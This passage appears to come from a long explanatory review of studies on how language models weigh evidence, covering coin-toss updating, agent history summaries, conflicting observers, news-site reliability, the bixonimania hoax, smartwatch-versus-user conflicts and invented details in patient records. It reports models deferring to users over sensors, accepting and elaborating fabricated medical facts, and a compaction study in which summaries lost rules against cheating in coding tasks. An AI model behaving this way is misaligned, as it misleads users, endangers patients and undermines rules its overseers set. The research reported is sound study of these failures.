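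But in Qwen3.8-27B the artificial belief survived new tosses at least as well as a real one. This may be because most of its layers carry information forward in a running state instead of retrieving it from the earlier text, but there was no comparable model without such layers to test this. Copying internal numbers from the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record did not transfer the weight in this model either. The short record's weight stayed at about 2, compared with 21 for the long one. The account fits most of the results, but the evidence for it is behavioural, and nobody has traced the mechanism inside the models.

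### Writing the counts down first

If the account is right, a model should do better when it first writes the counts into the text it will re-read. When Li and colleagues let them reason before answering, three of the open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B) wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. Sixty-four tosses then had a weight of 58 to 67 for both records and summaries. When the same models answered directly, the weight ranged from 17 to 30 for a record and from 16 to 107 for a summary.

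The models' final answers depended on the counts they wrote out, even when those counts were wrong. Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched its own miscount in 179 of the 183 cases where the true count would have given a different result. The models often miscounted records. After a record of 64 tosses and 16 new ones, they gave the answer that follows from the true counts 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. Counting was also slow, and one model typically wrote about 11,000 tokens for a long record.

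Reasoning helped less when the models were told a rate, which comes with no count of tosses to add. The models sometimes used only the new tosses and sometimes combined them with the source's rate in one of several ways. The resulting weights were between 3 and 9.

The commercial models were closer to the ideal. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64 in either form, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66. GPT-6 Sol gave a record 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. All three gave a rate they were merely told a weight of about 2 or less. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, and the other two models' replies don't show what they compute beforehand, so these models may also be counting first. The large errors in the table therefore apply to open models that answer directly, not to all 2026 models.

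### When notes replace the readings

The difference between a record and a summary matters in practice because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a model runs for hours as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, the software running it has to shorten the history. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a model summarise it, which shortens it by 90% to 99%, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the summary then becomes the agent's only record of that period and the starting point for the next summary.

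Suppose the chemical plant's assistant replaces its thermometer readings with a note that tank 4 runs hot about three-quarters of the time. The note would be the same whether 48 of 64 readings were high or 6 of 8. *KVMem* (2026) describes the general problem that two different histories can produce the same summary, and the agent can't tell from the summary which one occurred. If only 4 of the next 16 readings are high, the estimate should fall to 0.65 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, as in the coin example, but the assistant can't tell which case it is in.

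Including the counts in the note would preserve this information, but the model may still fail to use it. There is no simple correction, because some models give a summary too much weight and others too little. The assistant could write out the old and new counts and add them before answering, as the three reasoning models did. An ordinary program could also keep the tally and avoid the miscounts, though Li and colleagues did not test that.

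A note also turns observations into a report. Once the readings are gone, the assistant has only a statement about them and can't check it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that prose summaries lose the link between a tool's output and the decision that followed. Summaries can also drop instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in coding tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary lost about one of the rules. Saving the full history in a file did not consistently improve the agents' results, so keeping the original readings may not help unless the assistant rereads them at the right moment.

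A tank is also more complicated than a coin. The coin's probability never changes and each toss is independent, so 64 tosses are 64 separate pieces of evidence. A hot tank stays hot for a while, so 64 readings taken a minute apart provide far less evidence than 64 independent ones. Their order matters too, because a steady rise over the last ten readings could matter more than the number of high ones. Gupta and colleagues found that models give older tosses less weight than recent ones, which is a mistake with a fixed coin but often sensible with a tank. The coin task also leaves out broken sensors and mistakes in the summaries, since the researchers supplied correct counts every time.

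Experiments with gambles suggest that the form of the evidence matters beyond coin tosses. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles described either by their odds or by a list of past payoffs. Showing past payoffs instead of odds changed the choices of conversational models considerably and those of leading models trained to reason modestly. People came closer to choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff when they saw past payoffs.

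Models also differ in how much they change their beliefs in response to real scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read 16 pieces of evidence about a hypothesis. On average, reading the evidence multiplied the odds that Qwen3 gave to the correct answer by about 2.7, and those that Claude Opus 5 gave by about 1.4. Scientific findings don't come with a formula for the right amount of change, as coin tosses do, so these results don't show which model was closer to it.

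## Two sources disagree: recognising the reliable one and following it

In the coin experiments, a model was told how accurate its source was, but it had only one source. Often a model has two accounts that can't both be true. It then has to identify the more reliable source and use that judgement in its answer. Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested these two steps separately in *What Counts as Evidence?*, a preprint from October 2026. Several models identified the more reliable source almost perfectly but then didn't use that judgement in their answers.

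### Swapping the track records

The benchmark has 500 fictional scenarios, and 13 models answered 48 questions about each. In one scenario, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Two observers then disagree about where it was at 12:00, and the model has to decide which cabinet the evidence suggests it is in at 14:00. Neither observer has clear evidence. In some scenarios, each has a photograph that shows only the first part of the object's identifying tag.

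The prompt also includes eight earlier reports by each observer and the results of later checks. One observer was right seven times. The other was right four times, which is no better than guessing between two cabinets.

Zhang and colleagues then swap the track records and change nothing else. In the first version, the observer who supports the upper cabinet has the better record. In the second, the observer who supports the lower cabinet has it. In separate conversations, the model says which observer was right more often and which cabinet has more support. The effect of the swap is:

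effect = % choosing the lower cabinet when its supporter has the better record − % choosing it when its supporter has the worse record

A model that always follows the source with the better record scores 100 points, and a model whose choice never depends on the records scores 0. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Names the better observer | Effect of the swap on its choice (points) | Accuracy after a trusted check |
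|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 96.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 98.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 100% |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both name the better observer almost every time. GPT-6 Sol then sides with that observer in all 300 scenarios, while Qwen3.8-27B makes the same choice whoever has the better record. Claude Opus 4.7 changes its choice in about a third of the scenarios and GPT-5.4 in very few. The effects barely changed when Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which these models had correctly named the better observer both times, so the models are not simply overlooking the records.

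Less relevant features can influence a model's choices more than the sources' track records do. The order of the evidence in the prompt changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while the track records changed them by less than 1 point.

The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran with their providers' usual settings, so part of the gap may come from reasoning. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reasoning also brought Qwen3.8-27B's use of coin tosses close to the ideal. Reasoning would explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol only if their usual settings also differed in their use of reasoning.

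### Should the track record decide?

Zhang and colleagues do not mark either cabinet as correct, and a small effect is not always a mistake. By the rule for coin tosses, an observer with seven correct reports out of eight has an 8/10 chance of being right next time, and one with four out of eight has a 5/10 chance. The second observer's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no information. The first observer's report has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the two cabinets were equally likely beforehand, the better observer's cabinet now has a probability of 80%, so a model should change its choice when the observers' records are swapped.

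But the 10:00 record names one of the two cabinets, and binders often stay where they are. Suppose the model gives the binder a 90% chance of not having moved. If the better observer reports that it has moved, that chance falls only to 69%. The original cabinet would therefore be the right choice in both versions, and an effect of 0 would be reasonable.

The other results for the Qwen models weaken this defence. Qwen3.8-27B's choices changed by 44 points depending on whether a report described 12:00 or 08:00, which suggests that a later report can override the 10:00 record. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating facts already in the prompt just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26. The restatement should not have affected a model that had already weighed those facts. Organising the same facts as a ledger did not add to the effect, but a general instruction to consider each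 source's past reliability raised it to 64 points. The same instruction made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.8-27B was not part of this test, but in a separate one its effect stayed at 0 even when the exact counts came at the end of the prompt.

The recognition scores also overstate how well some of the models compare records. The Qwen models can rank two unequal records, but they usually rank equal ones too. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never answered that they were equal, and Qwen3.8-27B did so at most 3% of the time. GPT-6 Sol was right about 99% of these ties.

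### When a trusted check settles it

Another version of each scenario adds a trusted verification from 14:00 that gives the answer. With this added, 11 of the 13 models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, including those that had ignored the track records. The two exceptions, Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, often failed to answer in the required format throughout the benchmark.

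This is a much easier task, because the prompt includes the answer and a statement that it is trustworthy. Outside an experiment, a reading seldom comes with such a guarantee, and a model must decide which to trust when a sensor and a person disagree. Still, the result shows that the models' differences come from how they weigh uncertain evidence, since nearly all of them can read and use a clear statement.

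### One witness, two speakers

A second person who repeats a witness's account adds no evidence, just as the plant operator who only reads out the thermometer's display adds none. If the witness's account has a likelihood ratio of 4, the ratio is still 4 after someone repeats it. A second, equally reliable witness who saw the event independently and gave the same account would raise it to 16.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in steps. First, one speaker passes on a record once. Next, the same speaker repeats it. Then a second speaker passes on the same record. In the last step, the second speaker passes on an independent record instead. Each column of the table shows how many points the model's choices changed from the previous step. The first two numbers should be close to zero.

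| Model | Same speaker repeats the record | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.4 comes closest to the ideal. Half of Claude Opus 4.7's total change of 54 points happened before any new evidence arrived. GPT-6 Sol avoids this error, but when a speaker repeated a record, its choices moved 23 points in the opposite direction, which is hard to justify if the repetition adds no evidence either way.

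The model that makes the best use of one kind of information can neglect another. GPT-6 Sol always follows the observer with the better track record, while GPT-5.4 nearly ignores track records but responds strongly to independent evidence. In a different set of scenarios, where both observers had equally good or equally poor records, replacing shared evidence with independent evidence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1.

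### When the model has to know the source

A model that reads a figure on a news site has no list of eight checked reports to go by, so it needs prior information about the site's reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) tested whether models use such information. The 13 models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, but none from 2026.

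The benchmark, called Learn2Discern, has 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some come from trivia collections and real search queries, and others from surveys and economic statistics that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. A trial has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, which gives its prior.
2. The prompt adds that a named news site said the answer is a certain number. This claim is the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.
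3. The model answers again, which gives its posterior.

For example, a model might first say that Africa has 50 countries. The true number is 54, so the claim could be 18, 27, 54, 108 or 162. The experiment attributes claims to 132 real news sites, chosen to include popular and obscure sites of both high and low reliability. The reliability scores combine ratings from several organisations. Any claim can be attributed to any site, so a reliable site is no more likely to be right within the experiment.

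Ashkinaze and colleagues define source discernment as the rank correlation between the size of a model's revision, |posterior − prior|, and the site's reliability score. It is 1 if a more reliable site always produces a larger revision and 0 if there is no relation. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. They also compare pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier but different sites. The models made the larger revision for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of pairs, counting ties as half, when chance would give 50%.

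Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but both average correlations were very low, at 0.07 and 0.03. Larger and newer models were generally better at revising towards the truth and at keeping a correct answer, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. For example, GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, but its source discernment was only 0.03, below GPT-4o's 0.06.

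The measures probably exaggerate the failure somewhat. In about 36% of trials the model's first answer was already right, and the best response was to ignore any false claim from either site. Doing so produces a tie, which pulls the score towards chance. The correlation also pools questions with answers of very different sizes, so a move from 50 to 54 countries counts as tiny next to a change in a large economic figure. But the same problems affect the measured influence of popularity, which was still greater than that of reliability.

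### Misjudging a source or not using the judgement

A model could score badly because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't act on it. To tell these apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before revising their answers, and told them to revise more for reliable sites.

The models' reliability ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual reliability scores, so their knowledge was moderately accurate. Their revisions had a correlation of 0.09 with the actual scores and 0.46 with their own ratings. These results suggest that the models misjudged many sites and that their revisions only partly followed their own ratings, even when they had just written a rating down and had an instruction to use it.

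The 0.46 may even overstate how much the ratings influenced the revisions. The models saw the claim before they rated the site, so an implausible number could have led a model both to give a low rating and to make a small revision. Low ratings would then go with small revisions even if the rating had no influence on the revision.

### Is "the site said so" only hearsay?

The prompt contains only a user's claim that a site published a number, not the web page itself. A model might reasonably doubt that claim, especially if the number is absurd, so low source discernment could reflect sensible caution about the user.

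Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this with two small models, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, on 2,000 trials each. In one new prompt they told the model that it had searched the web and verified the site's statement, and in another they presented the claim as a search result. GPT-4.1-Mini's source discernment was 0.03 with the original wording, 0.04 with the verified statement and 0.03 with the search result. GPT-5-Mini's scores, in the same order, were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the check rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

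The objection is also weak in principle. Doubts about the user should make a model revise less for every site, but should not change which site has more influence. Source discernment depends only on how the revisions rank in size, so these doubts should not affect it unless the model thinks the user's word is worthless. Still, in both new prompts the model only reads a claim that a search took place. A model that ran the search itself and opened the page might behave differently.

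The research also included a survey of 299 American chatbot users. Ashkinaze and colleagues corrected an example partway through, so their results on source reliability come from the last 144 participants. Of these, 96% agreed that a chatbot should revise its answer more for a more reliable source, and 83% said they would trust a chatbot less if it did not. In the full sample, 84% agreed that a chatbot should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. This is a reasonable wish, but a chatbot can't apply it as a rule without first identifying which of its answers are correct.

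### Why both results can be right

GPT-6 Sol follows the reliable source every time in Zhang and colleagues' study, while no model in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, Learn2Discern, comes close. The studies tested different models on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the sources' track records in the prompt, so a model only has to compare them. In Learn2Discern, a model has to recall how reliable a site is, then decide how far to change a number. A model could do the first task perfectly and fail at the second, and GPT-6 Sol was not tested on the second.

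When the evidence for two options is otherwise equal, even a slight preference for one source can decide the choice, but the same preference might barely affect a numerical estimate. This would explain why Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found strong preferences for real, named sources. They gave 12 mostly small models pairs of articles with the same content but different sources and asked which was better. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the medical journal *NEJM* 96% of the time for a seminar on health and 19% of the time for one on computer vision.

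That preference is a sensible use of what a model knows about journals, but others in the same study were less sensible. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the prompt gave its name, but only 53% when the prompt gave its X handle. Prompts telling models to disregard the source were largely ineffective. So models can have strong preferences among sources that don't track reliability, as the larger effect of popularity in Learn2Discern also suggests.

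### Repetition can outweigh the source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented sources so that models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. They gave thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. One table might be attributed to a government registry and the other to a social media user with a made-up name. They then measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

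The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Repetition reversed the preference for institutions. When the prompt showed the social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media user. The repetition shifted their preference by 30 points on average, although the second copy contained nothing new. Two tables from two different users shifted it by 34 points. But a single table with both users' names on it shifted it by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered much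 more than the number of users supporting it.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, a repeated record had a much smaller effect on most models. They used mostly newer models and told them which original record each message passed on. Schuster and colleagues also required a one-letter answer with no reasoning beforehand, which may make a model more sensitive to repeated text.

An instruction to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with repeated tables as it had given without them, and combining this with an instruction about credibility. In a comparison between government sources and tables with no source, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the preference for the government. They trained only one small model, and their prompts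 were so simple that a program could have deleted the duplicate table. Duplicates are harder to find on real web pages, which repeat a claim in different words.

### The invented eye disease

In 2024, chatbots told people about bixonimania, a disease that a Swedish research team had made up to see whether language models would take it for real. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team at the University of Gothenburg attributed the condition to staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much.

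According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about the condition appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints on an academic networking site on 26 April and 6 May. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, does not exist, and one of the papers thanks a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the stated funders were the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad. Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) adds that the papers contained notes saying the work was invented.

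Oddity Central's *Bixonimania* reports that within weeks of the uploads, popular chatbots were presenting the condition as real and could diagnose it in a user who described sore, itchy eyes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in its incident entry *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), though the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. People may have made the same mistake, since the newsletter aicentral reports in *Bixonimania* that a peer-reviewed medical journal cited the fake research as genuine.

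Tangermann credits the story to a report in *Nature*, and the other accounts give much the same details. They may all rely on that report, so their agreement adds little evidence. None of them establishes whether the chatbots found the papers through a web search or had learned about the disease in training. The short delay makes a search more likely, at least for the earliest answers.

The hoax also differs from the experiments in that no second source contradicted it. No source mentioned bixonimania before March 2024, so everything a chatbot could find about the disease came from the people who had invented it, and comparing sources would have shown no disagreement.

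Checking the papers' provenance would have exposed the hoax without any medical knowledge. The acknowledgements and funders come from well-known fiction, and a search for the lead author or his institution would have found no independent trace of either. The lack of earlier medical literature was a weaker warning, because a newly discovered disease would also have none. Chatbots that treat novelty as proof of fabrication end up denying real breaking news.

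## A sensor contradicts the person: smartwatches and patient records

In the experiments so far, both sides of a disagreement were written statements. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, a May 2026 preprint by Zhang, Qin and Chen, tested what language models do when a person's statement conflicts with a list of measurements from their smartwatch. (This is a different team from Zhang, Jiang and Lu, who ran the cabinet experiments.) In the opening example, a watch's motion data indicate that the wearer is walking, but he writes that he is sitting at his desk.

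The models' answers almost always agreed with the wearer's statement. Zhang, Qin and Chen call this authority inversion, meaning that a model follows a user's statement over a sensor reading that the system's designer meant to have priority. But a model might also follow the wearer's statement because it can't interpret the measurements, and the study's figures support this explanation for the motion data.

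### Walking or sitting

The benchmark has 252 conflicts. In 144 of them, the readings are 14 numbers that describe movement, such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", an average acceleration along one axis. Another 48 use event logs from a smart home, which name the room where a sensor switched on. The last 60 use health readings, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute in someone whose usual rate is 65. Each conflict comes with a question and four possible answers, including one that fits the readings and another that fits the user's claim.

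The study's abstract mentions 576 conflicts across four datasets, but that is the number of motion conflicts multiplied by the number of models. Zhang, Qin and Chen generated all the readings, using statistics from real recordings, the sensor layout of a real apartment and clinical reference ranges. Two of the four datasets contain the same kind of motion data, so their close agreement adds little evidence.

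Four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters answered each question with a letter. They saw the question alone, with the readings, with the user's claim, and with both. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of answers that agreed with the sensor, with the user and with neither when the models had both the readings and the claim.

| Model | Motion data | Smart-home logs | Health readings |
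|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 10 / 90 / 0 | 55 / 15 / 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 90 / 8 | 10 / 83 / 6 | 5 / 12 / 83 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 8 / 92 / 0 | 25 / 0 / 75 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0 / 99 / 1 | 37.5 / 62.5 / 0 | 52 / 10 / 38 |

On the motion data, the models followed the user at least 90% of the time. The study's text gives the range as 88.8% to 100%, but the lowest rate in its results is 90.0%. In the results, 88.8 appears only as the percentage-point gap between how often Llama followed the user and how often it followed the sensor.

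The largest model did no better with the motion data than the smallest. Zhang, Qin and Chen used a version of Llama without any training in how to answer people, so a trained habit of pleasing users can't explain its answers.

### Readings in plainer form

The models followed the user less often when the readings were easier to understand. On average, they favored the user over the sensor by 97 points with motion data and by 65 points with smart-home logs, but favored the sensor by 25 points with health readings.

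Overall, the models followed the sensor more often than the user, but two of them usually chose an answer that neither supported. On the health questions, GLM-4-9B never followed the user, followed the sensor only a quarter of the time, and otherwise chose an unsupported answer. Llama chose such an answer in 83% of cases. Only the two Qwen models clearly favoured the sensor, and they agreed with it in just over half the cases.

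The three kinds of data differ in subject as well as wording. The health readings also include the person's usual values, which a reader needs to tell whether 95 beats per minute is high. The motion data include no usual values for comparison.

A fairer test changes only how the readings are written. When Zhang, Qin and Chen replaced the numbers with verbal descriptions, Llama's accuracy over all 252 conflicts rose from 4.0% to 15.5%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed at 15.1%, because a small gain on the motion data offset losses on the logs and health readings. On the motion data alone, the descriptions raised Llama's accuracy to about 15% and Qwen3-4B's to about 5%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so both models were probably still following the user most of the time.

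### How a reading reaches the answer

Zhang, Qin and Chen explain these results with geometry. When one of these models is about to answer, its internal state is a vector of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers. Each of the four answer letters also has a vector, and the model picks the letter whose vector best matches the direction of this state. A new line in the prompt changes the state, but most possible changes don't affect the choice between the four letters, just as a compass needle can tilt up or down without changing its bearing.

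To measure how much of a change matters, they define the context integration ratio:

ratio = size of the part of the change that affects the four letters / size of the whole change

For the motion data, the ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 for the readings and 0.07 to 0.17 for the user's claims. Zhang, Qin and Chen conclude that raw numbers change the model's internal state but barely affect the part that decides the answer, which an ordinary sentence affects more easily.

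They also argue that the readings' ratio is close to the 0.031 they would expect from a change in a random direction. That figure is correct for a vector of 4,096 numbers. For a vector of *n* numbers the formula is √(4 / (*n* − 1)), which gives 0.040 and 0.044 for the shorter vectors of the two Qwen models. Only Llama's ratio, 0.027, was at the random level. In the other three models, the ratio was 1.4 to 2.4 times the random level. A low ratio also doesn't rule out a strong effect. In the smart-home test, Llama followed the user 83% of the time, even though its ratio for the user's claims was only 0.038.

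Another measure, the authority alignment index, compares how strongly the readings and the claim each push the model towards their own answer when the model sees only one of them:

index = (push from readings − push from claim) / (|push from readings| + |push from claim|)

The index averaged −0.805 on the motion data, where −1 is the minimum. If the readings have no influence, the index is −1 however little influence the claim has. A model that understood the readings but gave the claim five times as much influence would score (1 − 5) / (1 + 5), or −0.67. A very low score therefore suggests that the readings had no effect even when no user contradicted them.

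The researchers also took 802 cases where a model had answered wrongly and pushed its internal state away from the user's answer and towards the sensor's. This corrected 80.2% of the wrong answers on average. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected none, so their true success rate is very likely below 0.4%.

This confirms that the direction they identified controls the choice of letter. But they calculated the push from the known correct answer, so it supplied information that the model may never have extracted from the readings. We would expect a push towards an answer to make the model more likely to give it.

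Removing the claim's influence is a more useful test because it doesn't tell the model which answer is right. When the researchers did this, the four models answered 4.7% to 30.0% of the motion questions correctly. Without that influence, models that understood the readings should have done much better than guessing.

### Could the models read the data at all?

A model that can't interpret the sensor data isn't being credulous when it believes the user. It can't use the data to tell walking from sitting, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the user's claim is the only usable evidence.

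The simplest check is to give a model the readings without any claim. Zhang, Qin and Chen report this check for Qwen3-4B and Llama, which answered correctly between 28.6% and 40.5% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These figures cover all 252 conflicts, and the health readings probably raised them. If the more accurate model answered a hypothetical 50 of the 60 health questions correctly, its accuracy on the other questions would be only 27%.

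*SensorLM* (2025) also suggests that the models can't read such data. It found that general-purpose language models performed near chance at naming activities from wearable sensor data, even with no user to mislead them.

Language models do much better with a component trained to translate sensor signals into vectors they can use. *STELLA* (2026) attached one to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The combined model identified activities with 96.7% accuracy on a dataset with 21 sensor channels and 86.9% on one with six. Most of this accuracy probably came from the component, since replacing the names of the activities with generic labels changed the figures by only about 0.3 points. In *SetCon* (2026), a language model with a trained motion component chose the right activity from four options in 82% of cases. Giving a model like this a false claim from the wearer would show much more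 clearly whether it defers to users.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) argues that prompting a model understates what it can do with time series data. The models might therefore have encoded the walking internally but been unable to use that information in their answers, which is close to what Zhang, Qin and Chen propose. Even so, they would not have compared the sensor data with the user's account and chosen to rely on the account.

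Zhang, Qin and Chen largely accept this. They answer the objection that distrusting a sensor can be sensible by saying that the models fail to process the numbers and are not judging the sensor's credibility. This makes "authority inversion" a misleading name for the motion results, but the practical danger is real, because a company could believe that its assistant combines the watch's data with the wearer's account when it uses only the wearer's account.

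The smart-home results are better evidence of deference. A log line that names the kitchen is easy to read, yet the three smaller models followed the user in 83% to 92% of these conflicts. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because the study doesn't report how well those models understood the logs when the user made no claim.

### A repair that ends at guessing

Zhang, Qin and Chen propose a fix called geometric authority calibration. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the question, then mixes the internal states from the two runs in the late layers, where the user's claim has the most influence. On the motion data, accuracy rose from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%.

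Guessing would give 25%. With only 64 or 80 questions in each dataset, that score would typically vary by about 5 points, so the repaired models did no better than chance. This is to be expected, because the repair mixes in the question on its own, which contains neither the claim nor the readings, and so weakens the influence of both. When there was no user claim to suppress, the repair lowered accuracy over all the conflicts from 28.6–40.5% to 23.0–29.0%.

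The repair still did better than asking the models to reason step by step, which gave 4% to 13% on the motion data. But for someone relying on the watch, a model that guesses is no more useful than one that repeats what the wearer said.

A more promising design would have an ordinary activity-recognition program interpret the motion data and give the language model its conclusion in words, along with the program's error rate. The model would then have a report from a source with a known track record. The cabinet experiments showed that some models use such records well and others ignore them. If a reading has to take priority, for example to trigger an alarm, the surrounding software can enforce that without relying on the model. Zhang, Qin and Chen also want designers to set such priorities explicitly for each use.

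### When the person should win

The sensor should not always have priority. Zhang, Qin and Chen consider the person's own report the most valid source for pain, tiredness, mood and comfort. The test from the tank example gives the same result, because a sincere report of pain changes when the pain changes, whereas a heart rate can rise without pain and stay normal despite it. A system may need both rules even for a single device, relying on the heart-rate sensor to detect an irregular rhythm and on the wearer to say how hard the exercise felt.

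The person may also be the only one who can explain a correct reading. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) notes that similar body signals can reflect stress, demands from the surroundings or a deliberate change in behaviour, and that sensor data alone can't separate them. The person may also know something about the watch itself, such as that a friend has borrowed it. Zhang, Qin and Chen rule this out by making the readings correct in every conflict.

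People who use these devices already compare the readings with how they feel. Some of the older adults interviewed for *Wearing Trust* (2026) believed a poor sleep score if they also felt tired and took it less seriously if they felt fine. One did the same with exercise and thought a high reading was exaggerated when they didn't feel much.

Checking a reading against how one feels is a sensible way to judge a score meant to reflect tiredness, but it works less well for something people sense poorly. A participant in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) was shocked when the sensors showed a high heart rate and concluded that their judgement was "quite wrong". Someone who accepts only the readings that match how they feel will never discover such an error.

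### Invented details in patient records

A related problem arises when a hospital model reads a patient's record that contains something false. In a peer-reviewed study published in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave chatbots fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom, sign or test. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* cites a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" as examples.

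Physicians designed the 300 cases, and six models answered them. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the models accepted the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases. Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the researchers worked, reports in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* that the models often also explained conditions or treatments that don't exist. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half. For GPT-4o, the error rate fell from 53% to 23%, according to Medical Economics.

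Unlike the smartwatch experiment, these cases contained no reading that contradicted the false detail. The models could only compare it with what they had learned in training and, as with bixonimania, failing to recognise a term didn't prove that someone had invented it. A doctor who had never heard of serum neurostatin would look it up or ask whoever wrote the note. The models could at least have said that they didn't recognise the term.

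The warning may be less useful than it appears, because it might also make models doubt rare tests that do exist. This would not show up in the figures, since every tested claim was false, as in Du and colleagues' experiment.

It is also unclear how well the cases represent ordinary mistakes. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review from May 2026, classifies the study as not mimicking real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Common errors, such as a result copied from another patient's record, may be harder to notice than an invented name because they look normal. Errors also differ in the harm they can cause. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a simple error rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although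 they would lead a clinician to do different things. Their orthodontic benchmark includes 45 questions that name something that does not exist.

### The same lie in a doctor's letter?

A larger study by Omar and colleagues followed in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers added a false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, collected health myths from Reddit, and used 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note with advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several models accepted the advice as ordinary.

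Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai gives nine models and over a million prompts, while Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false information, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt gives acceptance rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit material. Rates by model ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o to over 60% for Gemma-3-4B. Specialised medical training didn't reliably help, and one medical model accepted no false claims only because it refused to answer almost everything.

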